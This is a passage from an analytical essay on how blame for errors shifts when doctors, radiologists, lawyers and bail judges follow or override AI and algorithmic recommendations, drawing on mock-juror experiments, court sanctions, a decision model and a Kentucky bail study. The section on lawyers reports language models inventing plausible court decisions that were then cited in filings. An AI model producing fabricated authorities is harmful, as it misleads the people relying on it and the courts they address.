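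American jurors therefore seem to mark a doctor down as much for overriding nonstandard advice as for overriding standard advice. The ratings nearly tie when the advice is nonstandard, apparently because giving the standard dose makes up for most of that loss. If both options are standard care, as admitting a patient and sending him home often are, a doctor who overrides the system has nothing to offset the lower rating.

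The German results are less consistent. The physicians rated a doctor who chose a nonstandard dose significantly higher when the system supported that dose than when it advised against it. The German laypeople rated the two doctors almost the same. The system's agreement raised their ratings only when the doctor gave the standard dose, which is closer to the confirmatory use that Gerke recommends. The physicians were also the most lenient group overall, so laypeople, as potential patients, and physicians, as potential witnesses, disagree about how bad these decisions were.

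Tacconelli and colleagues report that the American results replicated the earlier pattern, but the effect of agreeing with the system was only about a third of its size in 2020. The newer study used a different recruitment company and slightly different wording, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. Tobia and colleagues had expected the advantage of accepting advice to grow as AI became more common in hospitals, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think most doctors do, but there is no sign of that growth so far.

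Averages like these could hide a split between people who think doctors should follow the AI and people who think they should stick to standard care. Tobia and colleagues checked for this and found that the ratings in each condition clustered around a single peak, whereas a split would have produced two. 77 per cent of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of an importance scale.

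Neither experiment included a doctor without an AI system, so the advantage of agreeing with the system could come from extra blame for overriding (an override penalty), reduced blame for following (cover), or both. The experiments show that doctors are judged more harshly for overriding the system than for following it, but not that having the system increases their blame (amplification). Tobia and colleagues say their results do not support any conclusion about whether hospitals should avoid introducing such systems.

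The ratings are also very different from verdicts. Only one of the sixteen averages falls below the middle of the scale, so participants mostly thought a reasonable doctor could have made even the worst-rated decisions. Because the patient was always harmed, the ratings also don't measure how often each choice leads to harm.

### Radiologists with and without an AI system

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in a randomized experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives fuller results. The experiment used two stories, in which a radiologist misses either bleeding in a patient's brain or a cancer. Members of the public, 652 in one group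 and 682 in the other, acted as mock jurors and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff (the patient or the family).

Each participant read one of five versions. The baseline version involved no AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it as well, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. The table gives the percentage who sided with the plaintiff.

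| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the system had found the bleed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher than in the baseline, a statistically significant difference. For the cancer, the increase was 13.5 points. This is an override penalty in the strict sense, because the radiologist made the same mistake with the same result in both versions. It is also the clearest evidence that AI advice can increase the blame for an honest medical error.

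The evidence that the system's agreement protects the defendant is much weaker. When the system had also missed the abnormality, support for the plaintiff fell by 6.3 points for the bleed and 1.7 for the cancer, and the researchers concluded that the system's agreement neither helped nor harmed the defence. But each version had about 130 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result for the bleed is compatible with a true reduction of as much as 18 points.

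Some jurors in the bleed case were told that the system's false omission rate was 1 per cent, meaning that one in a hundred of the scans it clears contains an abnormality. Among them, support for the plaintiff fell to 34 per cent, 22 points below the baseline. The fall in the cancer case was about 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. The researchers suggest that participants may have reacted differently to the two cases because of how severe the conditions and outcomes seemed.

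Giving jurors an error rate also reduced the override penalty. In another version, participants learned that the system had a false discovery rate of 50 per cent, meaning that half of the scans it flags are normal. Support for the plaintiff in the bleed case then dropped from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent, which is not significantly different from the baseline. In the cancer case it dropped only from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn otherwise.

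### Whether the penalty reflects a real difference in responsibility

There is a reasonable case for blaming the radiologist more when the system found the bleed. It had warned her about what went wrong, so she was closer to meeting the knowledge condition than a radiologist working alone. She had no such warning when the system cleared the scan. If we restrict the argument for amplification to advice that makes the user more aware of the relevant danger, we should expect blame to rise in the first case but not in the second, which matches the jurors' verdicts.

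Jurors may also have used the system's output as evidence of how difficult the case was. A bleed that software could detect was probably visible, and a competent radiologist should perhaps have seen it. If software that misses very few bleeds missed this one, it was probably hard to see. This reasoning has little to do with whether the radiologist respected the advice. A second radiologist's reading would provide the same kind of evidence, but none of the five versions included one.

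Hindsight makes the penalty harder to justify. When there are only two options, overriding the system is an error only if the system was right. Tobia and colleagues note that the decisions their participants rated least reasonable were also those in which the doctor rejected correct advice. Jurors judge the doctor knowing that the warning was correct, which she could not know when she decided. They also never see the false alarms she was right to dismiss.

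The doctor who reasoned correctly and sent home a patient with a 15 per cent risk could face such a jury if the patient died. The jurors would see that the warning was correct and that she ignored it, even though about 85 per cent of her system's warnings are false alarms. Telling them about the false alarms brings their view of the warning closer to hers when she made the decision.

The 50 per cent figure in the experiment is different, because an even chance of bleeding in the brain is very high. A radiologist who knew that half of the system's flags were correct had good reason to examine the flagged scan extremely carefully, and more reason than a radiologist with no system. Yet jurors who knew the rate treated the two radiologists about equally in the bleed case. They may have thought that the radiologist with the system had already ruled out the bleed through her own reading, or they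 may have mistakenly discounted the system altogether because they heard it was often wrong.

A lawyer could also choose which error rate to present. The family's lawyer would say that the doctor's system flags 90 per cent of seriously ill patients, and the doctor's lawyer would point to its false alarms. Both would be telling the truth, but Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that the choice could change the verdict.

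### Reading the scan twice

In a follow-up preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group tested whether the way a radiologist uses the system affects the penalty. The 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the system had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag.

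In the single-read group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) in the double-read group. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Penn State's March 2026 announcement of the published version, describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the plaintiff after a single reading, but these figures give a relative increase of 41 per cent.

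A second reading might remove the penalty entirely, since the double-read result is close to the 56.3 per cent that Bernstein and colleagues found for a radiologist with no AI. But that baseline comes from a different experiment, and the follow-up had no version without AI. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion before the system could influence it, and the follow-up doesn't separate these explanations. Either would count in favour of how she formed her belief, though the belief was just as wrong and the patient just as badly hurt.

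All the participants in this follow-up read about a system that had found the bleed, so reading twice might not help a radiologist whose system had also missed it. AJMC (2026) also notes this limit.

### Lawyers who followed the system

Lawyers who rely on AI for legal research have had very little protection from blame when they follow it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and dates, and lawyers have filed documents that cite them.

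In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* over a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. One of them had drafted it using his firm's own AI platform. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined his two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motion without checking the citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not enough to deter lawyers from citing nonexistent cases. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar.

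The High Court in London considered two such cases in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or took it from someone else, and compared this to the duty to check a trainee's work. It referred the solicitor to his regulator.

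The judges in these cases punished lawyers for failing to check what an AI system produced, not for consulting it. The comparison with a trainee implies that advice from a person would have been no better an excuse. Still, believing the system may have partly protected the lawyers, because it made their offence carelessness rather than dishonesty. A lawyer who deliberately made up eight cases would have committed a fraud on the court and could expect a much heavier penalty than $3,000.

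The sanctions can't show whether the lawyers would have been judged more harshly for overriding the system. No judge would sanction a lawyer for leaving out a real case that an AI system had suggested, and the other side would probably never find out. Lawyers also have a duty not to mislead the court, which has no close equivalent in setting a chemotherapy dose, and the judges in these cases were among the people the lawyers had misled.

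### What courts have decided about clinical advice

In medicine, no reported judgment appears to settle whether a doctor was negligent because she ignored an AI system's clinical advice, or because she followed it. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there were too few real ones. According to Penn State, most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years to reach a verdict. Tobia and colleagues argue that expected verdicts still affect settlements, because both sides bargain over what a jury would probably do.

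In English law, a doctor is not negligent if she acted in line with a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since the *Bolitho* case of 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a doctor does not breach her duty merely by declining to defer to a system that outperforms the average physician, because the test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and many systems provide very little that she can understand.

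This protects a doctor who overrides the system more than the mock jurors did, but not completely. English courts treat clinical guidelines as strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from them without an explanation risks being found negligent. If the system's recommendation matches the guidelines, a doctor who overrides it also departs from them. English law also takes into account any relevant knowledge a person has beyond the ordinary. A doctor who has read a well-founded warning might therefore have to meet a higher standard than one who never received it, which would be a legal form of amplification.

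According to a commentary in Physicians Practice (2026), courts and juries are unlikely to accept "AI told me so" as a defence, particularly from a doctor who did not exercise independent judgment. The commentary also predicts that medical records will need to show whether the doctor questioned or corroborated the recommendation, and why. These are predictions about future cases, but they are consistent with how judges have treated lawyers.

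### Accepted practice and the cost of checking

The doctors in the chemotherapy experiments got credit for following the system even when it was wrong, while the lawyers were sanctioned. Accepted practice explains part of the difference. The hospital in the experiments used the system routinely, so doctors there normally consulted it and acted on its advice. Lawyers normally read a case before citing it, but these lawyers cited the cases the system suggested without reading them. A doctor could make the same kind of mistake by accepting a recommendation without looking at the patient.

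A legal citation is also much easier to check than a chemotherapy dose. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out conclusively within a minute whether a case exists. The chemotherapy doctor can reread the file, consult a colleague or look for published trials, and still be unsure whether this patient needs five times the usual dose. It is reasonable to excuse a person for relying on advice that she could not have verified, and much less reasonable if she could have verified it with almost no effort.

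How easy it is to check also matters when someone overrides the system. A radiologist who receives a flag can look at the scan again in a few minutes, though a second look may not settle the matter. Jurors were much more forgiving when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the flag, as we would expect if they blame people for skipping a quick check. They might have blamed her more if the software had circled the bleed, because dismissing the warning would then have meant looking at the evidence and rejecting it.

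None of these experiments varied how hard it was to check the AI's advice, so this remains a guess based on cases that also differ in other ways. Researchers could test it by showing mock jurors the same missed bleed with two kinds of warning, one that marks the suspicious area and one that only labels the scan "abnormal". If ease of checking matters, jurors should punish the radiologist more for dismissing the marked area. They should also be more lenient towards a doctor whose screen shows only "admit", whether she follows or overrides the recommendation, because she had no quick way to check it.

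## How unequal blame gives a reason to follow the system

If a doctor expects more blame for an error when she overrides the system than when she follows it, she has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models mathematically how this incentive affects decisions. Its main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail, but the model covers any choice between a cautious option and a risky one, including whether to admit a patient or send him home.

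### Two errors and two penalties

In the model, the doctor and the system each have information the other lacks. The doctor has examined the patient, and the system draws on patterns in past records. She and the hospital agree on how bad each error is. As before, *C* is the harm of a needless admission and *L* is the harm of a missed illness. A doctor who decides alone should admit a patient when his probability of serious illness is above *C* / (*C* + *L*).

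McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal loss for errors made against the recommendation. Let *x* be the doctor's extra loss when she sends home a sick patient whom the system recommended admitting. Let *y* be her extra loss when she admits a healthy patient whom the system recommended sending home.

| Doctor's loss from | System recommended admission | System recommended discharge |
|---|---|---|
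| A needless admission | *C* | *C* + *y* |
| A missed illness | *L* + *x* | *L* |

The hospital's losses are still *C* and *L*, because a missed illness harms the patient equally whatever was on the screen.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill, once the doctor has taken the recommendation into account. If the system recommended admission, sending him home costs her *p*(*L* + *x*) on average and admitting him costs her (1 − *p*)*C*. Admitting him is better for her when *p* is above

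*C* / (*C* + *L* + *x*)

If the system recommended discharge, her threshold is

(*C* + *y*) / (*C* + *y* + *L*)

A larger *x* lowers her threshold for admitting the patient when the system recommends admission, and a larger *y* raises it when the system recommends discharge. Both changes make her follow the system more often.

The recommendation therefore changes *p*, which improves her decisions if she interprets the recommendation correctly. It also changes her threshold, although it contains no information about how bad either error would be.

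McLaughlin and Spiess give several reasons to expect such penalties. Bad outcomes often lead to audits or lawsuits, and a manager who hired a poor employee can explain the choice more easily if every assessment was favourable. They expect *x* to be larger than *y* in many settings. An insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but the doctor who ordered it is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. Nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, or how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

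### The doctor who admits against her own judgment

The doctor in the earlier example correctly puts her patient's risk at 15 per cent after the system recommends admission. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless admission, she should admit him only if his risk is above 20 per cent, so she should send him home.

If she also faces a penalty of 6 for missing an illness after overriding the system, her total loss from that error is 10, and her threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Since 15 per cent is above that threshold, she admits him.

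| | Sends him home | Admits him |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss for the doctor | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Expected loss for everyone | 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |

Admitting him lowers her own expected loss by 0.65 but raises the expected harm by 0.25. She still thinks, correctly, that he would be better off at home.

The bottom row leaves out the penalty itself. McLaughlin and Spiess mention that a designer might want to count some of it, since an investigation that ruins a doctor's career is a harm too. But damages she pays to a family are a gain for the family, so it would be a mistake to count the whole penalty as a loss to society.

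A penalty of 6 is large, since anything above about 1.7 would change her decision at a risk of 15 per cent. The penalties researchers have measured may be even smaller. When the system had flagged the brain bleed, mock jurors were about 1.3 times as likely to side against the radiologist who missed it. If a missed illness became 1.3 times as bad for the doctor, rising from 4 to about 5.2, her threshold would fall only to about 16 per cent. She would still send this patient home, though she would admit others whose risk was between 16 and 20 per cent. But she acts on the penalty she expects, and a frightened doctor may expect a far larger one than a jury would impose.

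The penalty matters most when the doctor is unsure. If her examination shows beyond doubt that the patient is well, she can override the system without risking the penalty, because she will not be making an error. McLaughlin and Spiess show that as the penalties grow without limit, she overrides only when she is practically certain. They also expect people with less experience of a type of case to follow the system more, because such people have less private information to weigh against its advice.

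This changes if overriding the system burdens the doctor even when she is right, for example with an hour of paperwork. If *d* is the size of that burden, her threshold after a recommendation to admit becomes (*C* − *d*) / (*C* + *L*), which reaches zero when *d* equals *C*. If the paperwork bothers her more than a needless admission does, she will admit a man she knows is healthy.

Penalties can also improve decisions if the doctor's priorities are poor. A doctor who considers a missed illness only twice as bad as a needless admission has a threshold of 33 per cent. If the hospital is right that it is four times as bad, a penalty of 2 for missing an illness against the system's advice would lower her threshold to the correct 20 per cent. But the penalty would correct her threshold only for patients the system recommends admitting, and it would make a doctor who already had the right priorities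 too cautious.

### Cover for sending a patient home

McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes extra losses for overriding the recommendation but no reduced losses for following it. Reduced losses are simple to add, because the doctor's threshold depends only on how much she would lose from each error given the recommendation she received.

Suppose another patient looks very ill, and the doctor puts his risk at 71 per cent, but the system recommends discharge. If the system has the same error rates as before, her estimate should fall to about 25 per cent. That is still above the 20 per cent threshold, so she should admit him.

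But suppose that following the system would halve her personal loss from a missed illness, from 4 to 2. Her threshold rises to 1/3. Her expected loss is now 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if she sends him home and 0.75 if she admits him, so she sends him home. The expected harm for everyone, however, is 1.0 if he goes home and 0.75 if she admits him.

The expected harm again increases by 0.25, but it falls on different patients. When a penalty leads the doctor to admit patients, most of those harmed are healthy people who spend an unnecessary night in hospital. When protection from blame lets her discharge patients she is worried about, those harmed are seriously ill.

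A penalty of 1 for a needless admission against the system's advice would also raise her threshold to 1/3. So if doctors discharge too many patients whom the system clears, we can't tell from their decisions alone whether they are seeking cover or avoiding a penalty. The right remedy depends on the motive, because a hospital could stop punishing doctors for needless admissions and still leave the cover in place. The evidence that observers grant cover is mixed, and it is weak among mock jurors.

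### Why amplification alone gives no reason to follow

Suppose advice makes every error cost the doctor *k* times as much, whether she followed it or overrode it. Her threshold becomes

*kC* / (*kC* + *kL*) = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The *k* cancels, so her threshold stays at 20 per cent. If *k* is 3, for example, her loss is 3 for a needless admission and 12 for a missed illness, and her threshold is 3/15. For a patient with a 15 per cent risk, her expected loss is 1.8 if she sends him home and 2.55 if she admits him, so she sends him home, as she would have done without the amplification. When McLaughlin and Spiess extend their model to risk scores, they call a score "recommendation-neutral" if it raises the losses from both errors in the same proportion, because such a score does not distort the decision.

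The threshold stays the same only if advice changes both costs by the same proportion. If advice instead added 1 to the cost of every error, the costs would be 2 and 5, and the threshold would rise to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The doctor would then discharge more patients, but she would do so whichever option the system recommended, so she would still have no reason to follow it.

So even if observers blamed users exactly as Constantinescu and colleagues' argument implies, users would have no incentive to follow the advice. They would have one only if advice raised the blame for errors made against it by a larger proportion than it raised the blame for errors made in line with it.

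### Whether the warning justifies the extra blame

This premise seems to follow from the knowledge condition. A doctor who overrides a recommendation to admit and misses an illness had a warning, like the radiologist whose system found the bleed. A doctor who follows the recommendation and admits a healthy man had no warning of that error, because the recommendation made a needless admission seem less likely (in the example, it lowered the patient's probability of being well from 95 to 85 per cent). The advice therefore makes the doctor more responsible for the missed illness but not for the needless admission.

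This supports less asymmetry than it appears to. A doctor with no system who estimates the risk at 15 per cent from something he notices at the bedside knowingly takes the same risk, so the knowledge condition gives no grounds for blaming her more than him. It does give grounds for holding her more responsible than a doctor who reasonably believed the risk was only 5 per cent. But taking the 15 per cent risk was still the right decision.

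The doctor also already took the warning into account when she tripled her estimate of the risk. If she is penalized more for an error because she was warned, she counts the warning a second time, because the penalty makes the error worse for her.

A penalty that depended on fault would not cause this problem. Suppose observers imposed the penalty of 6 only on doctors who overrode the system when the evidence put the patient's risk above 20 per cent. The doctor whose patient had a 15 per cent risk would then expect no penalty and would send him home. A colleague who habitually ignored the system would have a new reason to pay attention. But observers rarely know what risk the evidence supported. They see a recommendation to admit, a decision to discharge and a very sick patient, and these look the same whether the risk was 15 per cent or 60.

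The knowledge condition doesn't justify protecting every doctor who follows the system from blame, either. The doctor who sent home the patient with a 25 per cent risk had a warning too, from her own examination. If she discharged him because the recommendation would protect her, she knew more about the danger than a doctor who honestly underestimated it. She arguably deserves more blame than that doctor, even though observers may give her less.

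### Avoiding the system

Although uniform amplification does not affect what the doctor does with advice, it can affect whether she asks for it. Suppose an error counts 1.5 times as much against her if she consulted the system. Consulting is then in her interest only if 1.5 times her expected loss with the system is less than her expected loss without it, so the system has to reduce her expected loss by more than a third. If the multiplier is *k*, the reduction has to be more than 1 − 1/*k*.

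A useful system can fail this test. When a missed illness is nine times as bad as a needless admission, following the hospital's system for 10,000 patients, instead of sending them all home, cuts the harm from the equivalent of 4,500 needless admissions to 3,015, a reduction of 33.0 per cent. With amplification, the doctor's expected loss would be 1.5 × 3,015 = 4,522.5 if she consulted the system and 4,500 if she did not. She would therefore not consult it, and her patients would lose a benefit equivalent to avoiding 1,485 needless admissions.

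This calculation treats the doctor's whole loss as blame. If half of it is instead concern for her patients, and advice multiplies only the blame by 1.5, her total loss from an error rises by a quarter. The system then has to reduce her expected loss by only a fifth, and she consults it.

An override penalty can have the same effect as uniform amplification. Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless admission and a doctor faces the penalty of 6. If she never opens the system, she sends everyone home, at an expected loss of 2,000. If she opens it, she admits all the patients it flags, and her expected loss rises to 2,765. The hospital's patients would also be better off if she left it closed. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that, with penalties like these, in some cases any recommendation does more harm than none.

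Whether doctors can avoid blame by not consulting the system depends on how observers judge those who don't. If errors made without consulting an available system also draw 1.5 times as much blame, the extra blame no longer discourages consulting, and doctors benefit from consulting whenever it reduces expected harm at all. Doctors may also have no choice, because many systems display their warnings automatically.

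People might also consult a system and keep quiet about it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports Ling and Imas's finding that people under-report their use of AI because they want to look good. The paper also reports that people's concern about how someone they have just met will see their choices can distort their decisions, even when no money or reputation is at stake. A doctor who worries about her image might therefore hide the advice, avoid it or follow it too closely, depending on what she thinks others admire.

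### Other reasons for following

A doctor who admits a patient because the system recommended it may be acting reasonably. If the system's record raises her estimate of his risk to 25 per cent, he is above the 20 per cent threshold and she should admit him, regardless of how others might later judge her.

She may also follow the system to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out herself, which takes time or thought. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 to her and the effort of working it out subtracts 1. If she would be right 85 per cent of the time alone and the system is right 80 per cent, working it out is worth 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 and accepting is worth 8. She accepts, although she would have been more accurate on her own. If she is a doctor, the saved effort may be worth much less to her patients than the lost accuracy.

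Finally, the doctor may fear regret more than blame. McLaughlin and Spiess show that their penalties also follow from prospect theory, the psychological theory that people compare outcomes with a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. If the doctor's reference point is what would have happened if she had followed the system, missing an illness after overriding it is a loss. Weighting that loss 2.5 times as heavily as a gain gives the same 9 per cent threshold as a penalty of 6.

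| Why she admits him | Does she think admission is better for him? | Would she admit him if nobody could learn of the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts the system's record | Yes | Yes |
| She wants to save effort | She has not worked it out | Yes |
| She fears blame | No | No |
| She fears regret | No | Yes |

A hospital that only counts how often its doctors follow the system can't tell these apart. It could learn more by asking doctors to record their risk estimate before they decide, though a doctor who fears blame may adjust that figure too. Deleting the recommendation from the record would reduce the fear of blame but not the fear of regret, and would make real mistakes harder to investigate.

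### How the doctor's own information is lost

Combining the doctor's judgment with the system's is useful only if what she knows can change the decision. Suppose the system flags 300 patients with an average risk of 15 per cent, and her examinations divide them into 200 with a risk of 10 per cent and 100 with a risk of 25 per cent. If she admits only patients with a risk above 20 per cent, she admits the 100 and sends home the 200. The result is 75 needless admissions and 20 missed illnesses, which together do as much harm as 155 needless admissions.

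With a penalty of 6, her threshold is 9 per cent and she admits all 300, which leads to 255 needless admissions and no missed illnesses. Her examinations are as accurate as before, but they no longer affect who is admitted. The hospital also loses the chance to learn from her. When she overrode the system, the hospital could infer that she had seen something reassuring, but now its records show only 300 admissions.

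The loss isn't always this large. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the person and the machine each receive a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The risky option turns out badly if the two numbers add up to at least 1, and the machine recommends the safe option when its number is above one half. If the two errors count as harms of 1 and 4, as for the doctor, we can calculate the expected harm as follows.

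| | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.400 |
| With the recommendation, no penalty | 0.200 |
| With the recommendation, penalty of 6 | 0.207 |
| With the recommendation, unlimited penalty | 0.225 |

The penalty applies only to errors made by overriding a safe recommendation. Here even an unlimited penalty would remove only an eighth of the benefit of the advice, because the system's information is as good as the person's. Override penalties do much more damage when the person knows a lot that the system does not, as when a doctor's examinations can distinguish among the patients the system flags.

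### Withholding some recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the hospital can't remove the penalties, and ask how it should design the system with them in place. The system can recommend an option somewhat less often if people follow that recommendation too readily. For example, if doctors hardly dare to override "admit", the system should recommend it for fewer borderline patients. In the example with two numbers and a penalty of 6, the best system recommends the safe option 48 per cent of the time instead of 50.

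McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest giving no recommendation when the system's prediction is uncertain. If no penalty applies in those cases, the doctor returns to her proper threshold and uses everything she knows. She can also infer from the lack of a recommendation that the patient's risk is neither very high nor very low. They prove that, if no penalty applies in these cases, some way of dividing cases between "admit", "discharge" and no recommendation always does at least as well as the person or the machine alone.

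In the same example, adding a neutral option reduces expected harm from 0.207 to 0.136. Without any penalty, the option would still reduce expected harm from 0.200 to 0.133. Most of the gain therefore comes from having three possible messages instead of two, and only a little from relieving people of the fear of overriding.

Even when the system normally displays a probability, hiding some scores can improve the doctor's decisions if she faces an override penalty. Without the penalty, hiding a score could not help, because it only takes information away from her. Suppose observers treat any score above 20 per cent as a recommendation to admit. Scores of 19 and 21 per cent mean nearly the same thing for the patient, but the doctor faces the penalty only if she sends home the patient with the score of 21. If the hospital hid scores close to 20 per cent, she would lose very little information,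 and the penalty would no longer apply where it has the least to do with the patient's condition.

This works only if people regard silence as neutral. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when a withheld score suggests an especially high or low risk. A family's lawyer could ask why the hospital hid a score of 21 per cent for a patient who died, and some of the blame the doctor avoided would then fall on the hospital. Silence also doesn't help the patient in the main example if the system is confident about him and the doctor has good private grounds for disagreeing.

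Some experimental evidence supports designing advice around how people respond to it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked online participants to make 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on both the job and the applicant's personality type. Participants knew only the job, and the algorithm used only the personality type. Participants received different algorithms, based on different assumptions by the designers about when people follow recommendations.

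Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that its advice would change their decisions only when they were uncertain. With it, they outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm on its own. This result is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, in only 16 of which the person with an algorithm did best. They also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they received, and that designers could use this to make people's predictions more accurate.

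The hiring experiment rewarded participants for good decisions and did not punish them more for errors made against the algorithm. Its results support tailoring advice to what people already know, but it did not test whether withholding advice would make a doctor who fears blame feel free to use her own judgment.

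## What decision-makers do when advice affects who is blamed

McLaughlin and Spiess's model is hard to test. When a doctor admits a patient on the system's recommendation, the hospital's records don't show whether she believed the recommendation or wanted protection from blame. Most studies compare people who see a system's output with people who don't. The output usually combines a prediction with a recommendation, so if the two groups decide differently, the system may have changed what people believe about the case or how much blame they expect.

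A better test would leave the prediction unchanged and add only the recommendation. A 2011 Kentucky law came close to doing this.

### Kentucky's bail judges

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer interviewed each arrested defendant and then described the case by telephone to a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail.

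Throughout that period, the state used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. It had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points, including 7 for a pending case. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, and 14 or more meant high risk. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score. The state had set the points by statistically analyzing past cases, so the checklist is closer to a printed risk chart than to a modern AI system.

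In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a short reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright compares two theories of how recommendations affect judges. If recommendations only convey information, judges' decisions should not have changed, because a judge who already knew that a defendant was low risk learned nothing more about him from the recommendation. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, she should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants.

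The second theory assumes that judges worry about their reputations, which suffer from mistaken releases but not from needless detentions, because nobody can detect those. Once the law was in effect, a judge who mistakenly released someone could point out that she had followed the legislature's recommendation. The recommendation therefore protects judges who follow it without penalizing those who override it to detain someone, since a needless detention goes undetected either way.

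### How much more lenient the judges became

Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13.

Albright also compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who are very similar. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to release a defendant with a score of 13 than one with a score of 14. Part of that gap had other causes. The judge also heard "moderate" for the first defendant and "high" for the second, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

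The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have released more people because they were hearing the level for the first time, rather than because of the recommendation. To estimate how common this was, Albright compared release rates on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

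| Defendants | Baseline release rate without money bail | Increase (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| At the cut-off | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| At the cut-off, adjusted for newly heard risk levels | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |
| Minor charge and no risk factors | 66% | About 15 | 22% |

The last row is a separate check, on defendants with no record and a minor charge. Judges can easily see without a checklist that these defendants are low risk, so hearing the risk level should have made little difference. Judges still released many more of them after the law.

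(Albright's figures have changed between versions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives a 50 per cent increase for defendants just below the cut-off, based on the version of September 2024. In the version of April 2025, 50 per cent is the increase for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.)

The range of 30 to 40 per cent reflects only the adjustment for risk levels, not sampling error, which is considerable at the cut-off because the data cover less than three months before the law. The adjustment also assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both boundaries. I think the existence of an effect is much better established than its exact size.

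### What else could explain the Kentucky results

Albright's design rules out the simplest version of the belief theory, in which judges learned a defendant's risk from the recommendation. It doesn't show that the judges were seeking protection from blame, because Albright didn't measure how much blame they expected.

Judges may have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature. Before the law took effect, 90 per cent of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges released only about a third of them without money bail. The legislature was effectively telling judges that they had been far too strict. A conscientious judge might have accepted this and become more lenient even if nobody would have blamed her.

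The recommendation may also have given judges new information. A judge who sees "moderate" learns that a defendant is riskier than some and safer than others, but not how likely he is to miss court. If she had assumed a 40 per cent chance, a recommendation to release all such defendants might reasonably have persuaded her that the chance was lower. Albright's first theory predicts no change only if judges drew no such conclusion.

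Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was easier. To set money bail against it, a judge had to give a reason. This took just a few words, but judges had only a few minutes for each case and might not have had a good reason ready.

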